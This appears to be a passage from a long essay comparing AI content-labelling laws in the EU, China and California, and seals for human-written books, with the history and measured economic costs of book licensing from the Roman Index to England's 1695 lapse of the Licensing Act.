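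Under the EU's rule on text, a publisher need not label AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Sixteenth-century bishops would have recognized this exception. Human responsibility takes the place of the label, so a newspaper or a diocese can print an AI-drafted article on assisted dying without one if an editor has reviewed it and answers for it.

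China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, go further. Providers must add visible labels, such as a line of text or a spoken notice, and put their name or code and a reference number in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for this information and label a post as suspected AI content if they find traces of AI but no declaration. Nobody may remove or forge a label. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of who received it for at least six months. That record is the dangerous part for a critic of the government, and it is closer to the 1662 Act than to a plain statement that a machine wrote something. China also requires official approval of public chatbots, so it combines marking with control of content.

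California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and put a hidden label in the images, audio and video their systems generate. The hidden label identifies the company, the system and the time. The law distinguishes these facts about the system from personal information about the user, which the detection tool may not reveal. That largely answers the objection in *Talley*.

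| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, postponed from January |
| Hidden mark | Text, images, audio, video | Metadata in generated files | Images, audio, video |
| Visible label | Deepfakes, and public-interest text without a responsible editor | AI content generally, with exceptions on request | At the user's option |
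| Who must act | Providers and publishers | Providers, platforms and users who post | Large providers; large platforms from 2027 |

California's law leaves out text, the main thing a chatbot produces. This avoids relying on the weak evidence of origin that short and edited texts provide, but it also means the law doesn't cover an AI-written sermon or medical leaflet.

### Seals for human-written books

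Voluntary disclosure has not worked in the book trade. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and released between January 2023 and March 2026. None disclosed whether it contained AI-generated text. The researchers ran the full texts through detection software, which looks for a style typical of AI and needs no watermark. It classed 20 percent of the novels as containing substantial AI text, meaning more than a quarter of the book, and another 17 percent as containing a little. The software can mistake human writing for a machine's, but it is hard to believe that none of the novels contained AI text.

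Authors who used AI had little reason to say so. One reportedly released more than 200 romances in a year under 21 pen names. Pen names are an old and respectable custom, but these hid where the books came from, much as Marteau's address did. Amazon asks authors who use its self-publishing service about AI but doesn't show customers the answers.

Some writers have therefore adopted a label for human work, which authors can apply for if they want it. The Authors Guild, the largest American writers' organization, opened its "Human Authored" seal to members in January 2025 and to all authors in 2026. Jane Friedman, a journalist who covers publishing and belongs to the Guild, describes how it works. An author pays $10 per title and signs a licence agreement promising that people wrote the text. Authors may use AI for spelling, grammar, research or brainstorming. A commercial service checks the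 identity of non-members, each book gets a number in a public register, and the Guild limits how many books one person can certify in a year.

Nobody at the Guild examines the manuscript. Friedman first called certification without independent verification "not meaningful". Small presses had told her how much AI text they were finding in contracted books, and she guessed that a quarter to a half of their nonfiction contained some. She worried less about swindlers than about established authors who would not be fully truthful. She knew of no study in which the seal increased a book's sales, although her copyeditor said she would value a seal.

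The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, replied that no detector was accurate enough for the purpose. An author who lies breaks a contract, infringes a trademark and probably commits consumer fraud, and could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars. She thinks most authors are honest and that the legal risk will deter many of the others. She would prefer mandatory labels on AI text, but Congress has not required them.

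Her argument is sound but incomplete. A certification mark often rests on a contract, and the register makes a forged seal easy to spot. But a contract deters only if somebody can prove a breach. Without a reliable detector of AI text, the Guild would need a confession, a leaked draft or a careless mistake such as a chatbot's reply left on the page.

Two other schemes do check. Verify My Writing runs the manuscript through Pangram, a commercial detector, and awards its seal to texts that score at least 95 out of 100 for human writing. An honest author with a plain, regular style could fail, and a dishonest one could rewrite until the text passed. Books by People, a British organization that began certifying in 2025, asks publishers how they acquire and edit books, checks a sample of titles, and lets the publishers it approves use an "Organic Literature" stamp. This resembles the American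 bishops' approval of Catholic broadcasters. A publisher knows its authors, sees their drafts and has its own reputation at stake, which gives it better evidence than either a signature or a score, but novelists who self-publish on Amazon have no publisher to vouch for them.

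## What licensing suppressed and what it cost

Milton thought that licensing could not stop ideas from spreading, and for a long time people could test his claim only with anecdotes. Since 2021 several groups of economists and political scientists have tested it by counting books. Most draw on the Universal Short Title Catalogue, a database of books printed in Europe in the first centuries of print, or on J. M. De Bujanda's modern edition of the old Indexes. They measure the combined effect of the bans, inspections and trials that backed the licensing rules, and none of them counts the manuscripts that examiners refused.

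### Whether bans kept authors out of print

A fall in printing after a ban proves little by itself, because authors also go out of fashion. Becker and colleagues compared the change in printing of listed and unlisted authors after an Index was published, a method called difference-in-differences. They took authors with at least 25 recorded editions and checked whether each city's printers published anything by each author in each decade. For each Index, they studied cities within 500 kilometres over several decades before and after publication.

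Before the University of Paris issued its Index in 1544, an author it would list had a 2.3 percent chance of appearing in print in a given city in a given decade. Afterwards that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to unlisted authors, or about two-thirds. Listed and unlisted authors had followed similar trends before the ban, which makes it more likely that the ban caused the fall. The evidence that the ban also reduced the number of editions is weaker, because the fall could be due to chance when the comparison covers a shorter period.

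An Index had the most effect in the state that issued it. The fall after the Paris Index was 2.1 points in France and 1.3 points in nearby cities outside France. Older histories report that some printing moved from Paris to Lyon and other provincial towns, and that Dutch printers produced more of what Paris had banned. Becker and colleagues found little or no change in Spain and Portugal, perhaps because the Spanish Inquisition had prosecuted authors and printers for decades before it published a list.

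Some printers may have obeyed because they agreed with the Church. Becker and colleagues used the share of nearby towns and villages named after saints as a rough measure of local piety. After the Paris Index, the fall was 2.0 points in cities with many such neighbours and 0.9 points in the rest.

The bans also worked better on some authors than on others. The Paris and Venice lists of the 1540s reduced printing of both Protestant reformers and other listed authors. The Roman Index of 1559 and the Parma Index of 1580 had no measurable effect on printing of the reformers but still reduced printing of other listed authors. Becker and colleagues suggest that by then the Church could no longer suppress Protestantism and succeeded mainly in containing dissent among Catholics.

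They treat everything by a listed author as forbidden, although the Indexes named only particular works for about a third of these authors. The catalogue also leaves out books that disappeared without a trace, and banned books were probably the most likely to disappear.

### What printers lost

In the sixteenth century Venice printed about three-quarters of the books published in Italy, and until the 1540s its government left printers largely alone. In 1547 the republic lost its Protestant allies and needed the pope's goodwill, so it set up a court to deal with heresy. It never enforced the lists of forbidden books it drafted in 1549 and 1554, but it did enforce Pope Paul IV's Index of 1559.

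Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, followed 27 family firms that published in Venice both before 1540 and after 1575. Eighteen counted as exposed because they had published at least one book between 1520 and 1547 that later appeared on an Index, though such books made up only about 3.5 percent of their output. The other nine had published none.

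Until 1559, the number of new editions followed the same trend at the exposed firms as at the others. After that, the exposed firms published 6.6 fewer new editions a year relative to the others, a 49 percent drop from the roughly 13.5 that Comino and colleagues estimate they would otherwise have published. Excluding the banned titles reduces the drop only to 6.3, so most of the decline was in books that were not banned.

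However, the nine other firms are a poor baseline because they gained from their rivals' trouble. Comino and colleagues compared both groups with 20 German and Swiss firms and found that the exposed Venetian firms had lost about three editions a year each, while the other nine had gained about three and a half. So the nine firms' growth accounts for roughly half of the 49 percent gap. On these figures, the 27 firms together published about two dozen fewer editions a year, out of a combined output of around 190, which is a much smaller loss than 49 percent.

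Individual firms suffered more than the trade did. The exposed firms' market share fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the others, and they went out of business about 38 years sooner, though with so few firms the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 65 years. The three largest publishers were all exposed firms in the decade before the Inquisition came to Venice, but exposed firms held none of the top three places forty years later. After 1559, about seven new firms entered the trade each year, up from five and a half, but most of the extra ones closed within three years.

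Comino and colleagues offer three reasons why exposed firms did not switch to safer books. Publishers specialized, and a firm that knew how to edit and sell Italian verse could not easily take up Latin liturgy. Publishers also could not predict the next ban, since the Tridentine rules forbade obscene books without defining obscenity. Finally, a banned title could damage a firm's reputation with customers and writers. After 1559 the exposed firms became less likely to publish living literary authors, even ones who never appeared on any Index.

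The evidence can't separate these reasons. It is also puzzling that firms with many later-banned books did no worse than firms with one or two. Reputation could explain this, since one scandal may be enough to damage it. But we would see the same pattern if firms with later-banned books differed from firms with none in some other way that began to matter around 1559.

### How a small cut could grow over generations

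Scholars as well as printers could move to safer work. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable seventeenth-century Roman mathematician, gave up mathematics for canon law and became an authority on it. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to measure how such choices affected scholarship. They listed the members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750, noted whose works the Church had banned, and counted each person's publications in modern library catalogues. The median fell from 93 publications, including later editions, for Italian scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749, while the median for Europe as a whole hardly changed.

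To estimate how much of this decline censorship caused, they built a model with compliant books and revolutionary books that the Church might ban. Each generation reads a limited number of each kind and keeps the best idea it finds in each. Authors add new ideas and write one manuscript of each kind, and a printer publishes whichever looks like the better prospect. Censors remove some of the revolutionary books before the next generation can read them.

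The result is a simple rule. Let *o* be the number of revolutionary authors for every compliant one, and β the share of revolutionary books that censors remove. Then

oₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) × oₜ²

The ratio is squared because when a kind of book does well, later books of that kind have both more and better examples to learn from.

β cannot be observed directly, so Blasutto and de la Croix chose the values that best fit the record of banned authors and publications, which put β at 18 percent. For example, about 5 percent of scholars in the last period had a work banned, which is 18 percent of 29 percent. The table applies the rule to their starting share. They report the first and last rows, and the middle rows are calculated from the formula.

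| Generation | Revolutionary share without censorship | Share when censors remove 18 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% |
| 1540–1609 | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–1679 | 56% | 41% |
| 1680–1749 | 62% | 29% |

So a modest cut, repeated for three generations, leaves the share of revolutionary authors at half what it would have been. In the model, revolutionary books are also better, so average quality falls too. Blasutto and de la Croix attribute about half of the total loss to books people could no longer read and half to talent that moved into safe subjects.

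They state the total loss as a 43 percent difference in *average log publications* per scholar, which would have been 6.0 without censorship instead of 4.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, that rise of 1.8 means roughly a sixfold increase in publications, not a 43 percent increase. When they apply the same 43 percent to the actual Italian average, Italy ends slightly ahead of Britain, so by this estimate censorship explains all of Italy's lag. That is a large effect to attribute to one cause, though they did test others. Keeping Italian incomes from falling would have added 12 percent, and plague and shorter lives mattered less. Other versions of the model gave gains from removing censorship of 27 to 59 percent.

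The starting share is more doubtful. In this model, revolutionary authors gain ground without censorship if they start above 50 percent, but with 18 percent of their books removed, they have to start above about 55 percent. Italy, at 52 percent, falls between these two thresholds. If the true share had been 57 percent, the same censorship would only have slowed the new ideas down, and if it had been 48 percent, they would have declined even without censorship. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size depends on a starting share that nobody recorded.

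The estimates were different in an earlier draft, where Blasutto and de la Croix (2022) put the rate of censorship at 19 percent and wrote that it had "reduced" average log publications by 34 percent. That was probably a smaller loss than the published one, because the 34 percent, like the later 43, was probably how much higher the average would have been without censorship. The draft mixes the two measures elsewhere, describing the effect of falling incomes both as a 9 percent reduction and as output that would have been 9 percent higher. If "reduced" is taken literally, the loss is slightly larger than the published one, which is 30 percent (from 6.0 to 4.2).

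Scholars could also leave. Becker and colleagues traced 3,670 notable people in German-speaking lands and found that, among cities with the same total print output, those that printed more forbidden books attracted more of these people. The pattern held in Catholic cities but not in Protestant ones, where forbidden books were ordinary. This is only a correlation, and wealth and tolerance might have drawn both thinkers and daring printers to the same cities.

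### Which subjects suffered

Spain's Inquisition began work in 1478, and the country's great age of drama, poetry and painting followed. In *The Cost of Orthodoxy*, Cox and Figueroa (2024) argue that this is less surprising than it seems, because science declined while the arts flourished. They divided Europe into eight regions and calculated the share of printed books on science, medicine, mathematics, astrology or farming in each region for every decade from 1470 to 1700, giving 184 region-decades. Where an inquisition was active, that share was 3.2 percentage points lower than they would otherwise expect, a drop equal to two-thirds of the 4.8 percent average. The share of poetry, drama and other literature was about 1 point lower, against an average of nearly 9 percent, and that difference could easily be chance.

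The number of science books fell along with their share, so the share did not fall only because printers issued more of something else. The small number of regions is a bigger worry. Of the 54 region-decades with an active inquisition, 48 belong to Spain, Italy and the Southern Netherlands (roughly modern Belgium), so anything else that set those three apart after the mid-sixteenth century could account for part of the result. Cox and Figueroa also count France as free of heavy persecution, although the University of Paris had been banning books since 1544. The result is therefore more about inquisitions, with their trials and informers, than about lists of banned books.

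Comino and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Venice. Among the exposed firms, literature in Italian suffered most, and educational books, including science, showed no clear fall. Across the main Venetian firms, new editions in each literary category dropped from about ten a year to about five.

The two findings can both be right. The Venetian figures end in 1587, almost thirty years before the Congregation of the Index acted against Copernicus, while the European figures run to 1700 and cover Galileo's trial. Venetian printers also faced an Index that had just banned Boccaccio and Machiavelli, whereas the European average includes Spain, where playwrights prospered. Losses seem to have fallen on the subjects authorities were attacking at that place and time, and on those where publishers could not tell what would be attacked next. Religious books made up the largest group of banned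 titles in Venice, but the fall in religious publishing could not be distinguished from chance. Comino and colleagues think heresy was easier to recognize than indecency, so printers of prayer books could tell what was forbidden.

These studies agree on the main point, that censorship had effects well beyond the listed books, but they aren't independent. Several use the same list of banned authors or the same catalogue, and Blasutto and de la Croix set one version of their model to match Becker and colleagues' estimates.

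### Whether so few punishments could have done this

Many historians think that the Inquisition's critics have exaggerated its power. According to an article from CIUHCT, a Portuguese research centre for the history of science, the idea that a single institution ruined Catholic countries comes largely from the "Black Legend", a tradition of hostile writing about Spain. Cox and Figueroa summarize the case for the revisionist view before they answer it. The historian Henry Kamen argues that the Spanish Inquisition lacked the means to enforce its book bans. Ugo Baldini and Leen Spruit found that the Church objected to a few ideas, chiefly a moving earth, magic and divination, and left most scientific work alone. Most of the scientists it tried received fairly mild punishments.

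*Scholar says censorship was constant struggle during Spanish Inquisition* (Hellman, 2026) reports University of Kansas scholar Patricia Manning's view that the written word was very hard to control. Spain published an Index in 1640 and no other until 1707, and Manning suspects that the compilers could not agree on what to forbid. A listing did not always ruin an author. The Church put the satirist John Barclay on the Index in 1608, and eight years later the pope invited him to Rome, where he lived until his death. Jacobus Hyacinthus Serry, a professor at Padua, was a member of the Congregation of the Index and had several of his own books listed.

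Robin Vose concludes in a history of the Index that its bad reputation is overstated because every culture censors, according to the Catholic Herald's review, *The Index of Prohibited Books*. The reviewer thinks this avoids the question of why most Protestant cultures came to prefer freedom of expression to enforced orthodoxy.

Cox and Figueroa accept that the Inquisition punished few scientists, but argue that it didn't need to punish many. In 1559 it discovered a group of Protestants in Valladolid, burned fourteen people there and announced that owning a forbidden book could be punished by death. This could also deter scholars who were not Protestants. One Spaniard wrote that year that "one should think carefully before writing books".

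Cox and Figueroa used the biographies of 411 Spanish authors to record, for each year, whether an author had a close teacher or pupil, worked with someone on a book or project, or belonged to an intellectual circle. The share with any of these ties had been rising for sixty years. In 1559 it dropped by roughly half, and then it continued to fall. They ran the same test on 150 other starting dates and found significant drops only around 1559. Authors also became less likely to study abroad. Among those who attended a Spanish university, 9.3 percent of those who came of age before 1559 visited a foreign university, against 1.6 percent of those who came of age later.

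The second change is weak evidence of fear, because in 1559 the Crown of Castile banned study at most foreign universities and people may just have obeyed. The first is better evidence, but it relies on what biographers knew, and scholars who met in secret would leave the same record as scholars who stopped meeting. Many people were also punished in Spain in 1559, even if few of them were scientists, and trials there peaked at more than a thousand a year.

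Venice is the better test of whether a little punishment can deter many publishers. The Inquisition there brought 101 press cases between 1547 and 1585, fewer than three a year, and usually imposed fines below the legal level. But confiscation could destroy a business. When the authorities burned the Talmud in 1553, the printer Marco Antonio Giustiniani lost about 24,000 ducats' worth of stock, by his son's account, while the legal fines ran from 50 to 100 ducats. Even a small chance of a loss that large gave publishers good reason to avoid anything close to what was forbidden, and the fall in publishing among exposed firms suggests that many did.

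Baldini and Spruit themselves wrote that trials and bans "surely created a widespread climate of intimidation", so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The revisionists are persuasive that the Church rarely punished scientists and enforced its lists loosely. But that doesn't mean the effects were small, and the book counts suggest they were not.

### What carries over to AI rules

Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) think their findings are still relevant, because censorship may quell dissent but "comes at the cost of losing creative minds". However, none of this research covered AI, and the regimes it covered could burn a printer's stock and, in Spain, execute a reader. No proposal to authorize AI systems in Europe or the United States includes penalties nearly that severe.

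The findings bear most directly on mandatory approval. A company that cannot sell a chatbot until an agency permits it is in a similar position to a Venetian publisher after 1559. It can lose its whole investment, and it may not know what the agency will object to. The company would probably avoid a subject altogether instead of working out which answers were allowed, and business would probably move to rivals that had never touched the subject. Judging by the contrast in Venice between heresy and indecency, a clear standard should reduce both effects.

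A company without a voluntary seal can still sell its product, so these estimates are weak evidence of the losses seals would cause. They would become more relevant if schools, hospitals or app stores refused products without the seal, because a company denied one would then lose access to much of the market.

These studies also measure only the harm licensing did, not whether readers were better off without the banned books. The Church was trying to save souls, and no catalogue could show whether the bans helped. With AI, regulators could measure part of the benefit. For example, a regulator that required approval for medical chatbots could compare the number of dangerous answers it prevented with the number of useful answers that companies stopped giving.

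## Why the licensing systems eroded

The Roman Index stayed in force for 407 years, and England licensed books for most of the time between 1538 and 1695, even though some forbidden books got past both systems. A fault that licensing had from the beginning, such as careless examiners, can't by itself explain why it ended when it did, so something else must have changed.

### Too many books for the censors

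A Roman official complained in 1575 that printing ought to stop for years so he could clear his backlog, according to a New York Review of Books review of Robin Vose's history of the Index. By the end of the century, censors were copying titles into the Index from the catalogue of the Frankfurt book fair, the largest in Europe. They found other books only by luck, such as when a reader in Lima or Brussels took offence and sent one in, or when somebody translated one into Italian.

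The Index also became hard to use as it grew. It had 70 pages in 1559 and 400 by 1664, and the Spanish version reached 2,000 at the start of the eighteenth century. By then, an inspector searching cargo at the docks could no longer carry it with him and would have had to go to a library to consult it.

The Roman offices also obstructed each other. Vega and Weiss report in *Reading and Censorship in Early Modern Europe* that the Roman archives show delays, inefficiency and conflict between the Holy Office and the Congregation of the Index. In 1596, for example, the Holy Office objected that the Congregation's new Index still let bishops permit some Bibles in everyday languages, and the pope delayed the list until the Congregation added a note denying bishops that power.

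Rome was already short of censors in 1575, but the Index lasted another 391 years. Banning an author by name takes almost no reading. Vega and Weiss note that in the first fifty years of the Indexes, the various lists named 1,946 authors and condemned everything that 1,411 of them had written. The shortage made the system careless and arbitrary, and it did the most damage to work that needed close reading, such as expurgation.

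### Smuggled books and tacit permissions

A ruler could enforce a ban only within his own territory. Lists of banned books often worked at home, as the fall in printing after the Paris Index shows, but foreign printers could supply readers who were willing to pay. In the eighteenth century a publishing company in Neuchâtel, now in Switzerland, printed forbidden books for the French market. Smugglers carried them over the Jura mountains, and some insured their loads, charging a percentage of the value and repaying the owner if customs officers seized the books. French readers could still get the books, though at a higher price, and the profit went to foreign printers.

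French officials responded by bending their own rules. A book with full royal approval carried a censor's written judgment and the king's permission. When officials did not want to endorse a book but saw no point in banning it, they could give the printer a *tacit permission*. The printer could publish the book without the king's name on it, often under a false foreign imprint. Officials kept a private register of these titles. This kept the business with French printers and let the crown deny approving the contents.

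Chrétien-Guillaume de Lamoignon de Malesherbes, who directed the French book trade from 1750 to 1763, granted these permissions generously. In 1752 the king's council suppressed the first two volumes of the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work edited by Denis Diderot. Diderot's daughter later said that Malesherbes warned her father he was about to order a search for the manuscripts, then offered to hide them in his own house. Malesherbes wrote that a man who had read only the books the government openly approved would be almost a century behind his contemporaries.

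Many of his examiners were insiders too. Biagioli (2002), in *From Book Censorship to Academic Peer Review*, reports that about 40 percent of the royal censors in Paris in the 1750s belonged to a major royal academy, and almost 36 percent wrote for literary journals. The crown asked them only whether a manuscript threatened the king, the Church or morals, but they often commented on its style and originality too, much as they would have in a published review.

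The system went on for decades, though its officials appeared to have stopped believing in it. The crown roughly tripled the number of censors between 1700 and the Revolution of 1789. Other authorities could also punish a lenient censor. In 1758 Jean-Pierre Tercier approved *De l'esprit*, a book by the philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius that explained human conduct by self-interest. The Church and the high court of Paris condemned it, and Tercier lost his post. The next year the crown withdrew its permission for the *Encyclopédie*, whose publishers finished the text in 1765 under a Neuchâtel imprint.

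Tacit permissions probably prolonged French licensing by making it bearable for printers and authors. The system ended in 1789 because the government that ran it collapsed.

### Governments that took over the censoring

Rome could not seize a shipment of books in Venice or fine a printer in Madrid. It depended on Catholic rulers to do so, and their interests could change.

Venice began enforcing Rome's bans when it needed the pope's goodwill, and by the end of the century it needed that goodwill less. In 1596 the republic made Rome accept limits on what inquisitors could ban there without involving Venetian officials. Then in April 1606 Pope Paul V placed the whole republic under an interdict, which forbade its clergy to hold most services. He wanted Venice to repeal laws that restricted gifts of land to the Church and to hand over two clergymen it had arrested. The government ordered priests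 to carry on as usual and expelled the Jesuits, who obeyed the pope instead. Its adviser on theology, the friar Paolo Sarpi, led a pamphlet war against Rome, and each side banned the other's writings.

France arranged a settlement in April 1607, under which Venice gave up the two prisoners but kept its laws. Sarpi later advised the government never to let Rome forbid a book in Venice without the republic's consent. A papal ban on a defence of the Venetian state therefore had little effect in Venice, the centre of Italian printing.

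Venetian printers still needed a licence, which their own government issued until the republic fell in 1797. Other Catholic rulers later took similar control of censorship. From 1751 the Habsburg empress Maria Theresa moved censorship in Austria from the Jesuits to a state commission, which published its own catalogue of forbidden books. In 1777 the commission banned the catalogue itself because readers were using it to find interesting titles. Charles III of Spain ruled in 1768 that the Inquisition must hear a Catholic author's defence before it banned his book, and must submit each ban to the crown.

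The pope lost control of the press in these countries, but authors still had to satisfy a censor. A dispute between authorities over who should license books gave them no reason to abolish licensing.

### The English Act of 1662

England had no such rivalry between church and state, since the monarch headed both. Its licensing system depended instead on a trade guild. When the monarchy returned in 1660, the orders Parliament had made without a king, including those on printing, lost their force. Charles II at first suppressed books on his own authority, but mostly could do so only after publication. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, recounts that a bill to restore licensing failed in 1661 because the Lords wanted to exempt their own houses from searches. The next year the king told the Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the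 recent rebellion. Nine days later he signed a new bill, which barred searches of peers' houses without a special warrant from him or a secretary of state.

The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* divided the licensing of books among several offices. Judges licensed law books, secretaries of state licensed books on history and politics, and the Earl Marshal licensed heraldry. The archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London licensed almost everything else, including medicine and philosophy, and the universities could license what they printed. Each licenser had to certify that the book contained nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good morals. The printer put the certificate and the licenser's name at the front.

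Parliament said in the Act's preamble that the surest way to prevent seditious printing was to limit the number of presses. The Act reduced London's master printers to twenty, apart from the king's and the universities' printers, and allowed only four makers of type. A carpenter could not build a press without telling the Stationers' Company. Publishers had to enter each book in the Company's register, which also recorded who had the sole right to print it. In return for these privileges, the Company was to help find illegal books.

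Roger L'Estrange, who later raided John Twyn's workshop, thought this arrangement absurd. In 1663 he pointed out that many seditious tracts had appeared since 1660, yet only one bookseller had been prosecuted for them and none had been fined. According to *Liberating the Press* (Kazan 2023), booksellers cared more about catching rivals who copied their books than about catching heretics. They also wanted many printers, to keep printing cheap, while the printers wanted few. Some printers asked the king for a company of their own and hinted that they printed treason only because they could not otherwise earn a living.

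Prior approval worked badly. Licensers had no salary and often read only part of a manuscript. Edmund Bohun, a licenser, complained of having to read six or eight hours a day. Kazan cites a study of 458 items printed in 1668, of which only 52 carried a licence. Even in royalist Oxford, fewer than half did. Kazan accepts the view that the government never meant to check every book, and that it used a missing licence as an easy charge against books it disliked for other reasons.

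The Act was due to expire after two years. The *Licensing of the Press Act 1664* extended it briefly, and the *Licensing of the Press Act 1665* kept it in force until the end of the next Parliament's first session. Charles II kept the same Parliament until 1679, so the Act ran for another fourteen years. It expired in May 1679, when he cut short the new Parliament's session to stop it excluding his Catholic brother James from the throne. After James became king, he had Parliament revive the Act in 1685. Parliament renewed it for a short term in 1693, after William III and Mary II had replaced James.

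That last renewal met resistance. In January 1693 Bohun had licensed a pamphlet claiming that William and Mary ruled by right of conquest. The Commons had him arrested and asked the king to dismiss him. Eleven lords recorded a protest against the renewal, saying that it put all learning at the mercy of a mercenary and perhaps ignorant licenser.

### Locke's memorandum and the reasons of 1695

The philosopher John Locke wrote against the Act in 1693 to his friend Edward Clarke, the member of Parliament for Taunton, asking him to consider people who bought books as well as those who sold them. In 1694 he expanded his objections into a memorandum. He argued that people should be free to print whatever they would be free to say, and answer for it afterwards if they broke the law. He compared gagging people in case they spoke heresy or sedition to chaining their hands in case they hit someone.

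Most of the memorandum deals with trade. Locke called the Stationers "lazy" and "ignorant" and complained that their monopoly on ancient Latin authors produced ugly, inaccurate and overpriced editions. He thought it ridiculous for anyone to own the right to print a writer who had died before printing was invented. He suggested limiting printing rights to fifty or seventy years after the author's death or the first printing.

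A committee recommended renewing the Act in January 1695, but the Commons refused on 11 February without a formal vote count. The Lords put it back into a bill that renewed several expiring laws. On 17 April Clarke reported the reasons for leaving it out, and the House of Commons agreed to all eighteen of them. These are the main ones:

| Subject | What the Commons objected to |
|---|---|
| Sedition | The Act set no penalty for seditious writing, which ordinary courts could already punish |
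| Fees | It did not limit what a licenser could charge |
| Imports | Foreign books could normally enter only through London, where a shipment might rot while the importer waited for an inspector |
| Customs | An officer could not open a packet of books without the inspectors, though he could not know it held books until he opened it |
| Classical authors | Stationers sold poor editions at high prices and kept out better ones from abroad |
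| Employment | Trained printers could not set up in business, and master printers had to hire workmen they did not need |
| Searches | Messengers could search any house by day or night on suspicion |
| Penalties | Judges could impose any punishment short of death or mutilation |
| Favouritism | A printer named John Streater was exempt from the whole Act |

The Commons came closest to a general argument when it complained that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word. Members argued that if the Catholic James II had still been king, his licensers would have treated books against Catholicism as offensive. (The clerk reversed this by adding a stray "not".) Their point was that a vague standard means whatever the current ruler wants, which does not show that a precise one would be wrong.

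The nineteenth-century historian Thomas Babington Macaulay, in *History of England*, thought that this vote did more for liberty and civilization than Magna Carta or the Bill of Rights. He also thought the members did not know what they were doing, because they objected only to details. He wrote that "not a word is said" on whether unlicensed printing was a blessing or a curse. The list supports this, since most of its items are about trade, fees, searches and inconvenience.

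Still, Clarke had Locke's principle in front of him and left it out. His committee wanted to persuade the Lords, who had just voted to keep the Act, and complaints about mouldy books and high prices were more likely to move them than a defence of free printing. The list shows which arguments the Commons thought would succeed, but perhaps not everything its members believed.

The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May. They may have expected a replacement, because the Commons had asked Clarke's committee to draft a new printing law on the day it rejected the Act. *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (Deazley, 2008) describes a bill that would still have required licences for books on religion, law and politics. Clarke and his friends may not have wanted that bill. They wrote to Locke in March that the bishops were attacking the bill for failing to protect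 property, because property was "a very popular word, which Licensor is not". If the bill had kept the bishops' licensers, the bishops would have had less reason to look for another objection.

The bill did not protect the Stationers' exclusive rights to their books, a monopoly that had helped turn the Commons against the old Act. Fearing the loss of that monopoly, the Company petitioned against the bill, saying that its members and many widows would be "utterly ruined". Its opposition helped block the bill, which was still in committee when the session ended.

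### Why 1695 and not earlier

The Stationers had been unpopular for decades, and in 1644 Milton had already made most of the arguments against licensing. Kazan therefore looks for economic and political changes. By the 1690s, he argues, fewer people accepted that a king could grant exclusive trading rights. From 1694 the government also borrowed through new public institutions such as the Bank of England, and lenders wanted plentiful and reliable news.

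The first part of his explanation is well supported, since the Commons complained at length about monopolies and royal grants. The second part is harder to confirm, because public credit does not appear in the eighteen reasons. The Bohun affair and the memory of James II also mattered, since each party had recently seen licensers approve or forbid what it considered the wrong books.

A simpler cause is that Parliament had made the Act temporary. Supporters had to win a new vote every few years to keep it in force, and in 1695 they lost one. Dickinson warns that rules for new technology tend to remain after they become outdated because changing them takes so much effort, but the English Act avoided this by having an expiry date.

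### The end of the Roman Index

The Index had no expiry date, and Rome kept it long after most governments had stopped enforcing it. The Church did not authorize ordinary Italians to read a Bible in their own language until 1757. In 1917 the pope abolished the Congregation of the Index and gave its work to the Holy Office. The last edition of the Index, published in 1948, listed about 4,000 titles, and Church law still required Catholics to obey it. The Holy Office increasingly worked in private. In 1953 it reproached the novelist Graham Greene for portraying a drunken priest in *The Power and the Glory*, but it did not place the novel on the Index.

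By the 1960s senior churchmen were publicly criticizing the Holy Office. In November 1963, at the Second Vatican Council, Cardinal Josef Frings of Cologne called its methods a scandal to the world and said it should never condemn anyone without a hearing. Pope Paul VI reorganized the office in December 1965 with a decree that did not mention the Index. Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani, who ran the office, reportedly said that it could not keep up with the amount of modern literature. A predecessor had made much the same complaint in 1575.

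On 14 June 1966 the office announced that the Index no longer had the force of Church law. But the Index kept its moral force, because natural law still obliged Christians to avoid writings that could endanger their faith or morals. A Catholic could now read a listed book without risking excommunication, but had to judge whether it would do harm, which Rome had previously decided for everyone.

By 1966, when the Index ended, Rome had lost the governments that had seized books for it and, more recently, the support of some of its own bishops. Understaffing alone cannot explain the ending, since Rome's censors had been understaffed for four centuries.

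### What took the place of licensing

Governments kept controlling print after they stopped licensing it. In England, the officials who governed while William III was abroad declared in May 1695 that the courts could still punish seditious libel, writing that brought the government into contempt. Secretaries of state issued warrants to arrest suspects. Parliament treated printing reports of its debates as an offence and could jail the printer. From 1712 it also taxed newspapers. Deazley counts twelve attempts over ten years to regulate the press again by statute. Only one, a law against blasphemy, succeeded.

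The new controls were still much looser. The government seldom prosecuted unless Parliament demanded it or an attack was especially bitter or persistent. London had about 50 printing presses in 1695 and 150 ten years later, according to Kazan. A printer opened in Bristol within weeks of the lapse, and by 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week.

The Stationers finally got protection for their books in the copyright act of 1710, but on different terms. The act gave the sole right to print a new book to its author, or to whoever had bought the right, for fourteen years, with fourteen more if the author was still alive. Owners of the rights to existing books got twenty-one years. The 1662 Act had combined protection of property with official approval of a book's contents. Under the 1710 act, publishers still entered titles in the Company's register, but no official had to approve the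 contents.

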